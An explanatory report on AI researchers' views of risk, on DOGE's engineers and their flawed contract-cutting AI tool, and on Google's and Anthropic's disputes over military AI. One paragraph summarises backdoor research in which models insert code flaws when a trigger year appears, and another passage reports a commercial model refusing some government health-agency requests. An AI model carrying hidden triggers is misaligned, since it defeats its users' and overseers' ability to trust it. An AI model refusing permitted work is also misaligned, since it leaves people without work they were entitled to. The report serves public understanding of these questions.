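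The survey team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. Of these, 7,595 (7.6%) started the questionnaire, 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. A random sample of that size would give precise estimates, but these respondents chose whether to take part. If 3% of them held some view and 10% of the people who did not answer held it, the true share among everyone invited would be about 9.7%, which depends almost entirely on those who did not answer. More than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey also provides less evidence about the companies that build the largest models.

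O'Donovan and his colleagues hand-sorted 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by careless or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. The team called this result a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to long-term, speculative risks.

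The small share of researchers who named extinction as their main worry in mid-2024 is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Another 4.0% named the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values, which many people regard as the cause of the existential risk. The question also allowed only one greatest worry, so somebody who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity could still have answered "fraud". This would fit with the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which more than a third of researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or higher.

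Researchers' worries also varied with their gender and their expectations about AI. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%). Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most tasks) was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or control and 2% named hype. Among those who did not, 1% named existential risk or control and 10% named hype. All of them had published AI research, so these differences were not simply between people who understood the technology and people who didn't.

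### How far the public agrees

O'Donovan and his colleagues took some of the questions they asked AI researchers from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Researchers and the public chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced contact between people.

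They disagreed much more about benefits.

| | AI researchers, 2024 | British public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks or balance them | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

The researchers came from 92 countries, so the comparison is rough, though those based in Britain gave much the same answers as the rest. Self-selection is unlikely to explain a gap this wide, and other surveys have also found a gap. In 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Researchers know more about what AI can do, which may justify some of their optimism, but they also chose to work on it and benefit from its success. Many members of the public may have been thinking of customer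 service chatbots, such as those that have replaced banks' telephone lines.

Only one in four researchers thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available text or images, and two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects in the real world.

Researchers had much less to say about giving the public a part in decisions. About 200 of those who wrote down a worry were concerned that the public understands AI poorly, while about four were concerned that the public has too little say. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Similar shares of researchers in universities, companies and government agreed that computer scientists were best placed to understand those risks. That view fits badly with the researchers' own worries, because malicious use, misinformation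 and lost jobs depend largely on what criminals, voters and employers do, and computer scientists have no special knowledge of that.

### Lack of ability or lack of support

Two-thirds of researchers in the survey accepted responsibility for the effects of AI, yet few authors in 2021 proposed any way to reduce harm. Much of the evidence suggests they hardly tried, because they had little time, no training and nothing to gain. The Hacker News commenter would say instead that they don't know how.

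Kimberly Do and three colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists for a study published in 2023. Most thought it important to consider unintended consequences, but few did. They had no procedure for it, and their careers depended on publishing quickly. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers also struggle to reach people with different perspectives, and usually consider harm only when a conference asks for a statement or after something has gone wrong.

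Researchers are better at identifying the social effects of their work when they have help. The longest statement in 2020, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Ashurst and colleagues note that some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis. The statement listed fraudulent student essays among the likely misuses, two and a half years before ChatGPT brought that problem to schools, but included little about jobs. In a 2024 experiment, Rock Yuren Pang and colleagues gave 15 computer scientists a tool that collects news reports of harm from earlier technologies. The participants thought of more harms, and more varied ones, with the tool than when they relied on their own knowledge or searched the web.

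In 2022 a committee of the US National Academies recommended that researchers consult social scientists and ethicists at the start of a project, when they can still change the design (Stanford HAI, *Computer Scientists Can’t Treat Social and Ethical Impacts as an Afterthought*, 2022). Stanford University already required applicants to one of its AI grant programmes to discuss possible harms with a panel from several disciplines before they received any money. In a survey after the first year, 58% of researchers said this had influenced the design of their project, though those hoping for another grant had a reason to praise the process.

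Even with support, researchers cannot foresee every effect of their work. The committee gave the example of cookies, small files that let a website remember its visitors. They made online shopping easier, and companies then used them to track people across the web. John Hennessy, a member of the committee and the chairman of Google's parent company, said that earlier attention to privacy could have prevented much of this tracking. But Lou Montulli, who invented cookies in 1994, has said that he did think about privacy, and that he decided against giving each browser a single identifying number because it would have allowed such tracking. He understood the technology, but he did not foresee that a new kind of advertising business would place its own cookies through thousands of sites at once.

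All the studies of impact statements measured effort, by counting words, topics and hours, and none measured whether the authors' predictions were right. The 1,898 statements from 2020 are public, so someone could now compare them with how people have used the work since, and check whether authors who spent longer on their statements made better predictions.

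## Software engineers inside government: the Department of Government Efficiency

Researchers who wrote impact statements could only describe how others might use their work, but in January 2025 President Donald Trump gave software engineers and technology executives a direct part in running the American government. Mittelsteadt had complained that officials defer to technical advisers. Officials can turn down advice, but many who dealt with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) felt unable to refuse.

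On his first day in office, Trump signed an order renaming the US Digital Service, a team of engineers in the White House, the US DOGE Service. The order also created a temporary organisation inside it that would end on 4 July 2026. Despite its name, DOGE was not a department, which only Congress can create. Each agency also had its own DOGE team, generally a leader, an engineer, a personnel specialist and a lawyer, according to *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which checks federal spending for Congress. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was DOGE's public leader. Many recruits came from his companies or from Silicon Valley start-ups, and *Wired* identified six engineers aged 19 to 24.

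The order required agencies to open all their unclassified records and software to DOGE, whose staff soon had access to systems that handle federal payments, personnel files and Social Security, the public pension programme. Formally, they mostly advised agencies. A second order, in February, gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants in consultation with their DOGE teams, and agency officials signed the cancellations. White House lawyers told a court that Musk had no authority to make decisions, but Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE.

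Musk left at the end of May 2025, and DOGE had in practice shut down by the end of that year (Williams, 2026, *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy*). Musk had first spoken of cutting $2 trillion, but when the temporary organisation formally ended, DOGE was claiming $215 billion in savings (Mion, 2026, *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*). The DOGE website put this at $1,335.40 per federal taxpayer (Burgat, 2026, *DOGE Got Audited, and the Receipts Were a Mess*).

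### People aged 150 in the Social Security file

DOGE's engineers searched the master file of everyone who has ever had a Social Security number. In February 2025 Musk published a table of the ages of people in the file with no recorded death. It listed about 20.8 million as 100 or older, including 1.3 million in their 150s.

Anyone who knew the programme would have recognised the problem, because the agency's inspector general had reported on it in July 2023. The inspector general counted 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier whose records had no date of death. Most had died before the agency kept electronic death records. Only about 44,000 of them were receiving payments, roughly half the number of centenarians then living in the United States. Since 2015, the agency had also automatically stopped payments at age 115.

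Musk joked that "a lot of vampires" were collecting Social Security and suggested that this might be the biggest fraud in history. He could have checked the idea against the number of recipients. About 69 million people receive Social Security, so if the government had been paying everyone in his table, they would have made up three in ten recipients.

The administration had just promoted the agency's acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, for cooperating with DOGE. On 19 February he said that the people in the table were "not necessarily receiving benefits", but Trump read the figures to Congress two weeks later. In May DOGE announced that the agency had marked 12.3 million people listed as over 120 as dead. This was useful because the inspector general had found people using centenarians' Social Security numbers to report wages, but it could save almost nothing in pensions. The inspector general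 estimated that all improper payments, most of them overpayments to living people, came to nearly $72 billion over eight years, less than 1% of benefits.

Some of Musk's critics made a similar mistake by guessing at the contents of a government database from general knowledge of computers. Programmers said online that the agency's old software, written in the language COBOL, filled in missing birth dates with a day in 1875, which would make those people 150. The theory spread widely, but it doesn't fit the table, which has no spike at 150 and lists more people in their 140s than in their 150s.

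### The list of cancelled contracts

DOGE published its savings on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. Federal databases give two figures for each contract: the most the government could spend on it, and the amount it has committed so far. DOGE said it subtracted the second from the first and counted the difference as money saved.

A contracting officer would know that the first figure works like the limit on a credit card. Somebody who cancels a card with a $10,000 limit after spending $1,000 hasn't saved $9,000. Agencies often set high limits so they can order more in an emergency. They also sometimes have to pay a supplier to end a contract early. ABC News reported that suppliers had already delivered everything on about a third of the contracts in one early version of the list. A White House official told the network the method was conservative because it left out money already committed.

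DOGE's first list of savings, in February 2025, included $8 billion from an immigration agency's contract that was worth at most $8 million. The largest errors on later lists were less obvious. For one contract to run computer services at military hospitals, DOGE listed $62 million as committed and $1.76 billion as saved. The military's health agency had persuaded DOGE not to cancel the contract, so DOGE saved nothing, but the claim stayed on the page (Defense News (2026)).

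| What was counted | Claimed savings | Independent finding |
|---|---|---|
| All cancelled contracts (Nat Malkus) | $52.2 billion | About $17.8 billion |
| 21 defence and health contracts (GAO) | $7.5 billion | $77.8 million in commitments withdrawn |
| The military hospital contract (GAO) | $1.7 billion | Nothing |

Malkus, of the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, estimated what the cancellations would actually change, and told CBS News that the government can avoid spending up to a contract's limit by not placing more orders. *Politico* counted only money that agencies had taken back, which it put at about $1.4 billion in August 2025. The two estimates differ widely because they treat future spending differently. Lowering a contract's limit can prevent later spending. The Air Force, for example, cut the value of one computing contract by $3.75 billion, compared with the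 $4 billion that DOGE claimed (Washington Technology's *GAO to DOGE* (2026)). GAO counts such cuts as possible future savings because nobody knows how much the Air Force would have bought, and some agencies moved the work to other contracts.

Reporters and suppliers found many of the errors, and DOGE corrected some but made others harder to find. By the end of March 2025 it had removed the details that identified 3,506 foreign-aid contracts, and GAO could trace about half of these contracts only because it had already downloaded the details. Even excluding foreign aid, contracts that no agency had cancelled made up 39% of the claimed contract savings. DOGE last updated the page on 1 January 2026 and never answered GAO's questions.

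### An AI tool for veterans' contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, joined its DOGE team on 17 March 2025 and finished the first version of an AI tool the next day. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code. The tool gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract and prompted it to find the contract's value, then to judge whether the VA could do without the contract. Lavingia called the contracts the VA could do without "munchable".

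VA staff would have known that the first few pages of a contract contain little about what the work is for, and that the correct value was in a public database. The model read the wrong numbers and valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia had told it to spare "direct patient care" without explaining what hospitals need to provide it, so the model flagged the VA's internet service. ProPublica also describes a contract that the model labelled munchable after finding no information about it. The contract paid for inspecting the ceiling lifts that nurses use to move patients. Lavingia's instructions also favoured flagging contracts for work that VA staff could do themselves, although the VA had frozen hiring.

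The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The VA's press secretary called this kind of review a "commonsense precedent" and said that the agency's own experts checked every decision several times. Lavingia agreed that people made the decisions. He told ProPublica that VA staff had corrected the wrong values, and that he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on his list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Nobody has shown how many the VA cancelled because of the tool.

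The tool probably did less harm than the cuts made by hand before Lavingia arrived. In *Facing painful cuts, the VA reported dubious savings to DOGE*, Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine describe how DOGE picked out more than 870 contracts, many of them labelled "consulting" or "research". VA staff objected to many of the cuts, but VA leaders approved them. Within two hours of the announcement, the department's acting health chief listed more than 100 cancellations that could damage clinical trials, cancer care or suicide prevention. The VA halted the cancellations the next morning. By the time Lavingia proposed thousands more, he said, "the power had shifted back".

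In September 2026, the VA's inspector general reported that the department had cancelled contracts worth $1.1 billion, not the $120.9 billion it first reported (Oliverio (2026), *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that on 21 February 2025 contracting staff received 1,049 items to review in less than 11 hours, which would have given a single reviewer 38 seconds for each. But contracting staff had generally followed the rules for ending contracts, and *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026) quotes officials as saying that the cuts had no negative impact.

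### The defenders' case

DOGE's defenders can point to software that works. The government used to process its employees' retirements on paper, in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania. A DOGE team led by Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, pushed the personnel office to move applications online in 2025, though the office had begun building the system earlier. DOGE also had agencies cancel unused software licences.

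They also say that agencies resist change, and the Social Security file is good evidence of this. The agency had known for years about the missing deaths, but in 2023 it declined to fix the records because that would cost at least $5.5 million and bring little benefit to its own work. Under pressure from DOGE, it marked 12.3 million people as dead in 11 weeks. Defenders can add that voters had elected a president who promised to cut waste, so DOGE had a better claim to act for the public than the biologists at Asilomar. But Congress decides what the government spends, and it had already approved most of the programmes DOGE was cutting.

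Some of DOGE's errors also began with the agencies. Fahrenthold and his colleagues found that the VA reported cancelling at least 34 contracts that did not appear to have been cancelled, and claimed credit when a hospital chaplain died. DOGE was supposed to check such claims but posted them instead. An official told the inspector general that DOGE's representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended".

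### HealthCare.gov and the US Digital Service

Engineers had gone into government before with much better results. HealthCare.gov, where Americans buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, opened on 1 October 2013 and crashed almost immediately. Six people enrolled on the first day. Later that month the White House brought in a small group of engineers, including Mikey Dickerson of Google. They found that the staff had no way to see how the whole site was performing, so they set up monitoring. They also stored the most frequently requested data where the site could fetch it quickly, which cut the average page load time from eight seconds to two, according to Steven Brill's 2014 account in *Time*. Dickerson ran two short meetings a day, at which the people who knew most about a problem spoke first, whatever their rank. Most of those people worked for the contractors who had built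 the site. By December the site could handle 50,000 people at once, and about eight million signed up for insurance that season through the federal and state sites.

The team that rescued HealthCare.gov had an engineering problem. Congress had already decided who should get help with insurance, and anyone could see whether a page loaded. President Obama set up the US Digital Service in 2014, with Dickerson in charge, to do similar work elsewhere in government. At the VA, its staff learned that the online application for health care opened only with particular old versions of common software. They filmed a veteran trying and failing to open it, showed the film to senior officials, and built a form that worked in any browser. Lavingia came to the same department in 2025 with similar skills, but he had no chance to watch a veteran try to use his work.

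The comparison is imperfect because the Digital Service usually worked with agencies that wanted its help, and much of what people know about its successes comes from those who worked there. But software engineers were on both sides of the dispute over DOGE. Some of the same engineers were still at the Digital Service when Trump's order turned it into DOGE. In February 2025 the new leadership dismissed about 40 of them, and 21 others resigned together, writing that they would not use their skills to "compromise core government systems".

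Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the Digital Service, makes the broader case for hiring technologists in *Recoding America* (2023). She argues that legislators and officials write rules without involving anyone who builds software, and only find out later that nobody can turn the rules into a working service. Whether a form can apply a rule is a technical question, so her argument holds despite DOGE's failures. It supports hiring engineers to work beside people who know the programme, but not putting engineers in charge of deciding what to cut.

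### Were the engineers to blame?

The misread death records and spending limits fit the argument that expertise in one field does not transfer to another. DOGE's engineers could query the databases, but they did not know what the entries meant to the people who kept them. Following Ballantyne's advice to test an answer on a colleague from the other field would probably have prevented the Social Security claim.

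But ignorance of government doesn't explain all the mistakes. The Wall of Receipts reported total lease savings of $113 million, but the savings for the leases listed below that total added up to only $53.5 million, according to GAO. A model that gives 1,100 contracts the same value has plainly gone wrong, and a programmer is well placed to notice. People who weren't engineers made similar errors. VA officials told Congress that a $74 million contract was worth $21 billion, and according to the inspector general, they were unfamiliar with contracting terms.

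DOGE's mandate explains more than ignorance does. DOGE had told the VA to cut 10% of its $67 billion in contracts before anyone had looked for the waste. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an early version of his tool was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that he had added clarifications only for cases in which the model had flagged too few contracts, and ignorance alone would not have led him to correct errors in only one direction.

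DOGE's speed did damage because nobody could see the results quickly. The HealthCare.gov engineers also worked fast, but a bad change showed up on their monitors within minutes. If the VA stops inspecting ceiling lifts, nobody may notice until one fails. Secrecy then kept errors from being corrected. Lavingia published his code with Musk's permission, and outside experts found its faults, whereas GAO spent a year on the savings list without getting an answer from DOGE. Working inside the government, Lavingia found less inefficiency than he had expected, and DOGE dismissed him after he said so publicly (Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025)).

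## Who sets the limits on military AI: Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

The engineers who resigned from the Digital Service in 2025 could withhold only their own work. A technology company can refuse on a larger scale by turning down a customer or writing limits into a contract. Google turned down work for the Pentagon in 2018. Anthropic sold to the Pentagon with conditions, and in 2026 the government punished it for refusing to drop two of them.

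### Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department set up Project Maven to apply AI to drone video, because its analysts could watch only a small part of what the drones recorded. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles. Most Google employees learned of the contract in early 2018, and in April more than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology".

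Managers had already assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories answered that the military, once it had the software, could easily use it to help with those tasks. They were right about how the military would use Maven. In 2024, years after Google had left the project, an American official said Maven's software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The signatories also predicted that the project would irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to recruit. Nobody can test this, because Google gave way. On 1 June 2018 the head of its cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract.

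Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google would not build weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated "internationally accepted norms". It would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. Robert Work, who had set up Maven while deputy defence secretary, objected that better analysis of drone video could save soldiers and civilians.

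The signatories' skill in computer vision didn't help them judge whether drone strikes were justified, but they needed no expertise to say they didn't want to contribute to them. Their refusal changed what Google did but had little effect on the Pentagon. The data-analysis company Palantir took over much of the work, and in 2024 the army gave it a contract worth up to $480 million for an expanded version.

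In February 2025, less than seven years after making its pledge, Google removed the list of things it would not build. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security. The new principles promised human oversight and respect for international law. No law had required the old pledge, so Google could drop it without outside approval.

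### "Any lawful use"

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It relaxed its usual terms so these agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but it kept two bans, on "mass surveillance of Americans" and on "lethal autonomous warfare". By the second, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meant weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved.

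In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its limits with one clause allowing "all lawful uses". Amodei exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, for three months. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

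Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that Congress had passed to keep sabotaged or compromised equipment out of government systems. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

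### Two bans with different reasons

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The first reason is mainly technical and the second is mainly about values.

In his statement of 26 February, Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to run them. He had told Michael in January that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the military's expertise in its own operations. Makers have a strong claim to be heard on reliability, since Anthropic has tested Claude on far more tasks than any customer has.

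But a weapon's reliability also depends on its sensors, the weather and an enemy trying to fool it. The armed forces know more about these conditions, and they have firing ranges and combat footage. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do. Whether a weapon is reliable is therefore a hybridized question in Ballantyne's sense, and each side had evidence that the other lacked.

Testing could answer much of the question of reliability. To be 95% confident that a weapon picks a wrong target less than once in 10,000 attacks, the Pentagon would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a mistake (three divided by the error rate). Engineers can say whether anyone has run such trials, but they have no special authority on whether one wrong target in 10,000 is acceptable. The answer may depend on how often soldiers make the same mistake. A limit based on the failings of today's models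 should also come with a test for lifting it. Amodei said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that it had not accepted.

Anthropic's staff know no more than other citizens about how much privacy Americans should have. But Amodei also argued, drawing on technical knowledge, that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". American agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant. If an analyst needed one hour a year to study one person's movements, watching 330 million people would take about 165,000 full-time analysts. The cost of hiring them protected most people even where the law did not. A language model could do much of the reading for the price of the computing.

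AI researchers are well placed to say that this is now cheap, but lawyers know better what the law allows, and Congress can change the law. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would write limits on both uses into law for every supplier.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). But the dispute was about more than who wrote the rule down, because "lawful" covers more than Parnell's statement suggests. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Analysing purchased records may be legal too.

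### An elected government and its supplier

The government's best argument is that people who answer to voters should make decisions about defence. Americans elect the president and Congress, and Congress can forbid a weapon or refuse to pay for it, but the public cannot vote Amodei out. A company that decides which lawful operations its product may serve therefore takes part in defence decisions without having to answer to voters. The appeals court in Washington accepted this argument, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

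The practical argument is that a supplier's limits could make an operation fail. It is unclear exactly what "lethal autonomous warfare" covers. Software that shoots down a swarm of incoming drones might have to act faster than anyone could approve each shot. Michael stated in the court case that on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. Anthropic was presumably trying to be flexible, but there would be no time to negotiate an exception during a drone attack.

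Two incidents added to the Pentagon's worry. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad, which news reports identified as the capture. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use of Claude. In the other incident, in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the government's public health agency, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

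Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the most careful version of the government's case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but objects to a supplier that takes the business and keeps control over lawful military uses. A general can plan around one company that won't sell more easily than around dozens that each sell with their own list of forbidden uses.

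Anthropic can answer that it hid nothing. Its terms had included the two bans from the start, and the Pentagon's security officials cleared the company while those bans were in force. Hegseth said he had other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one of them. When Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco first considered the case in March, she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*).

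The contract terms could not have stopped an operation, either. Once a copy of Claude is on military systems, Anthropic cannot see it, change it or switch it off, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. If an officer had broken the terms in an emergency, Anthropic could have sued afterwards, but a refusal trained into the model takes effect at once. The Pentagon reasonably feared that a model might refuse in the middle of a battle, but that risk comes from training, and the two sides were negotiating over a contract.

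An election also does not give officials a right to any particular seller's work. Norbert Wiener refused to send his wartime report to a researcher working on guided missiles. He did not need to be an authority on foreign policy to do so, and the government was still free to ask someone else. Voters also have trouble holding officials to account for secret programmes, and most military uses of AI are secret.

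The government has the better claim to decide what its forces do, and Anthropic to decide what it sells. These claims conflict only over conditions that still bind the buyer after the sale. A buyer who dislikes such conditions can stop buying, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. The courts had to decide what the Pentagon could do beyond that.

### Two laws and two rulings

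Hegseth used two laws. Congress passed one, section 3252, after a Senate committee warned in 2010 about attacks on the military's computer systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires companies to challenge decisions made under it in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. A D.C. Circuit panel ruled against it two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

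| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as needed, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
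| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come before the penalty | Could come afterwards, because the matter was urgent |
| Result | Designation and both public orders set aside | Designation stands |

The judges were partly answering different questions. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the judges disagreed about the motive, based on much the same events.

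Lin relied on the government's own words. In his announcement, Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memorandum, Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin also pointed to conduct that made little sense if officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat, and by April officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics.

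The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic would not sign, and the timing partly supports this. Amodei had argued for AI regulation for years without losing a contract, and the penalty came the day after he refused. But he refused in a public statement, so the timing also fits Lin's explanation.

The government changed its technical argument. Michael's memorandum warned of "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a war. By the summer the government no longer relied on the backdoor claim and argued that Anthropic could build unwanted behaviour into the next version before delivering it. Its lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would check hardware (ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). The majority in Washington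 agreed that new versions were the problem, because the Pentagon could not keep using an old model indefinitely.

Anthropic's own research gives this worry some support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), its researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, so a maker could hide something that ordinary tests might miss. But any AI company could do the same, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining question was whether Anthropic could be trusted, and the judges in Washington left that judgement to Hegseth.

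Their ruling applies beyond this dispute. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Henderson, who had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*), thought Congress had meant people who act by deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's demands and becoming a national security threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly complains that the law has changed from a shield against foreign spying into a means of pressure on contractors. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies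 that sell to the government, so unlike Henderson it has an interest in the outcome.

The majority replied to Henderson that a narrower measure would have been slow and uncertain. They wrote that Hegseth made "a clean break" to avoid examining every use of Claude by every contractor. That is a good reason for removing Claude from military systems but a weaker one for using a law about sabotage, since the Pentagon could have ended its contracts and told its contractors to use something else.

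In practice the designation is narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Government lawyers told Lin that under section 3252 military contractors could still use Claude for their other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Lin's order also blocks Trump's government-wide ban. But the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems, including those that contractors run for it. Anthropic had estimated that all the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

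On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company had received less protection than foreign groups accused of terrorism (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse expected the court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that sided with the president's administration (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

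### What other companies signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Trump's ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included the same two limits. But the contract allowed use for all lawful purposes and described the limits largely by citing existing laws and policies. A few days later, after complaints from the public and some of its staff, OpenAI added a sentence ruling out intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

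Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his employees. He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but his criticism has some force, because a limit that only repeats the law adds nothing where the law has not kept up with the technology. OpenAI's arrangement may still be stronger in one respect. Anthropic had stricter terms but no way to see whether anyone was following them, while OpenAI said that its models would run only on cloud computers, with its own safety software and with cleared OpenAI engineers involved.

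Employees tried to stop the companies from undercutting each other. Several hundred people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse what Anthropic had refused. After the designation, 38 employees of leading AI companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Lin's court. They argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage debate among the people best placed to understand how the technology could cause a catastrophe, but they did not claim a right to decide how the military uses AI. This was their strongest argument, because the public depends on specialists who feel free to describe what can go wrong.

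Not every AI company kept refusing military work. In 2018 Google gave in to its employees over Maven after two months. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to turn down classified military work, but that same week *The Information* reported that Google had signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose.

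## The dispute over the pace of frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

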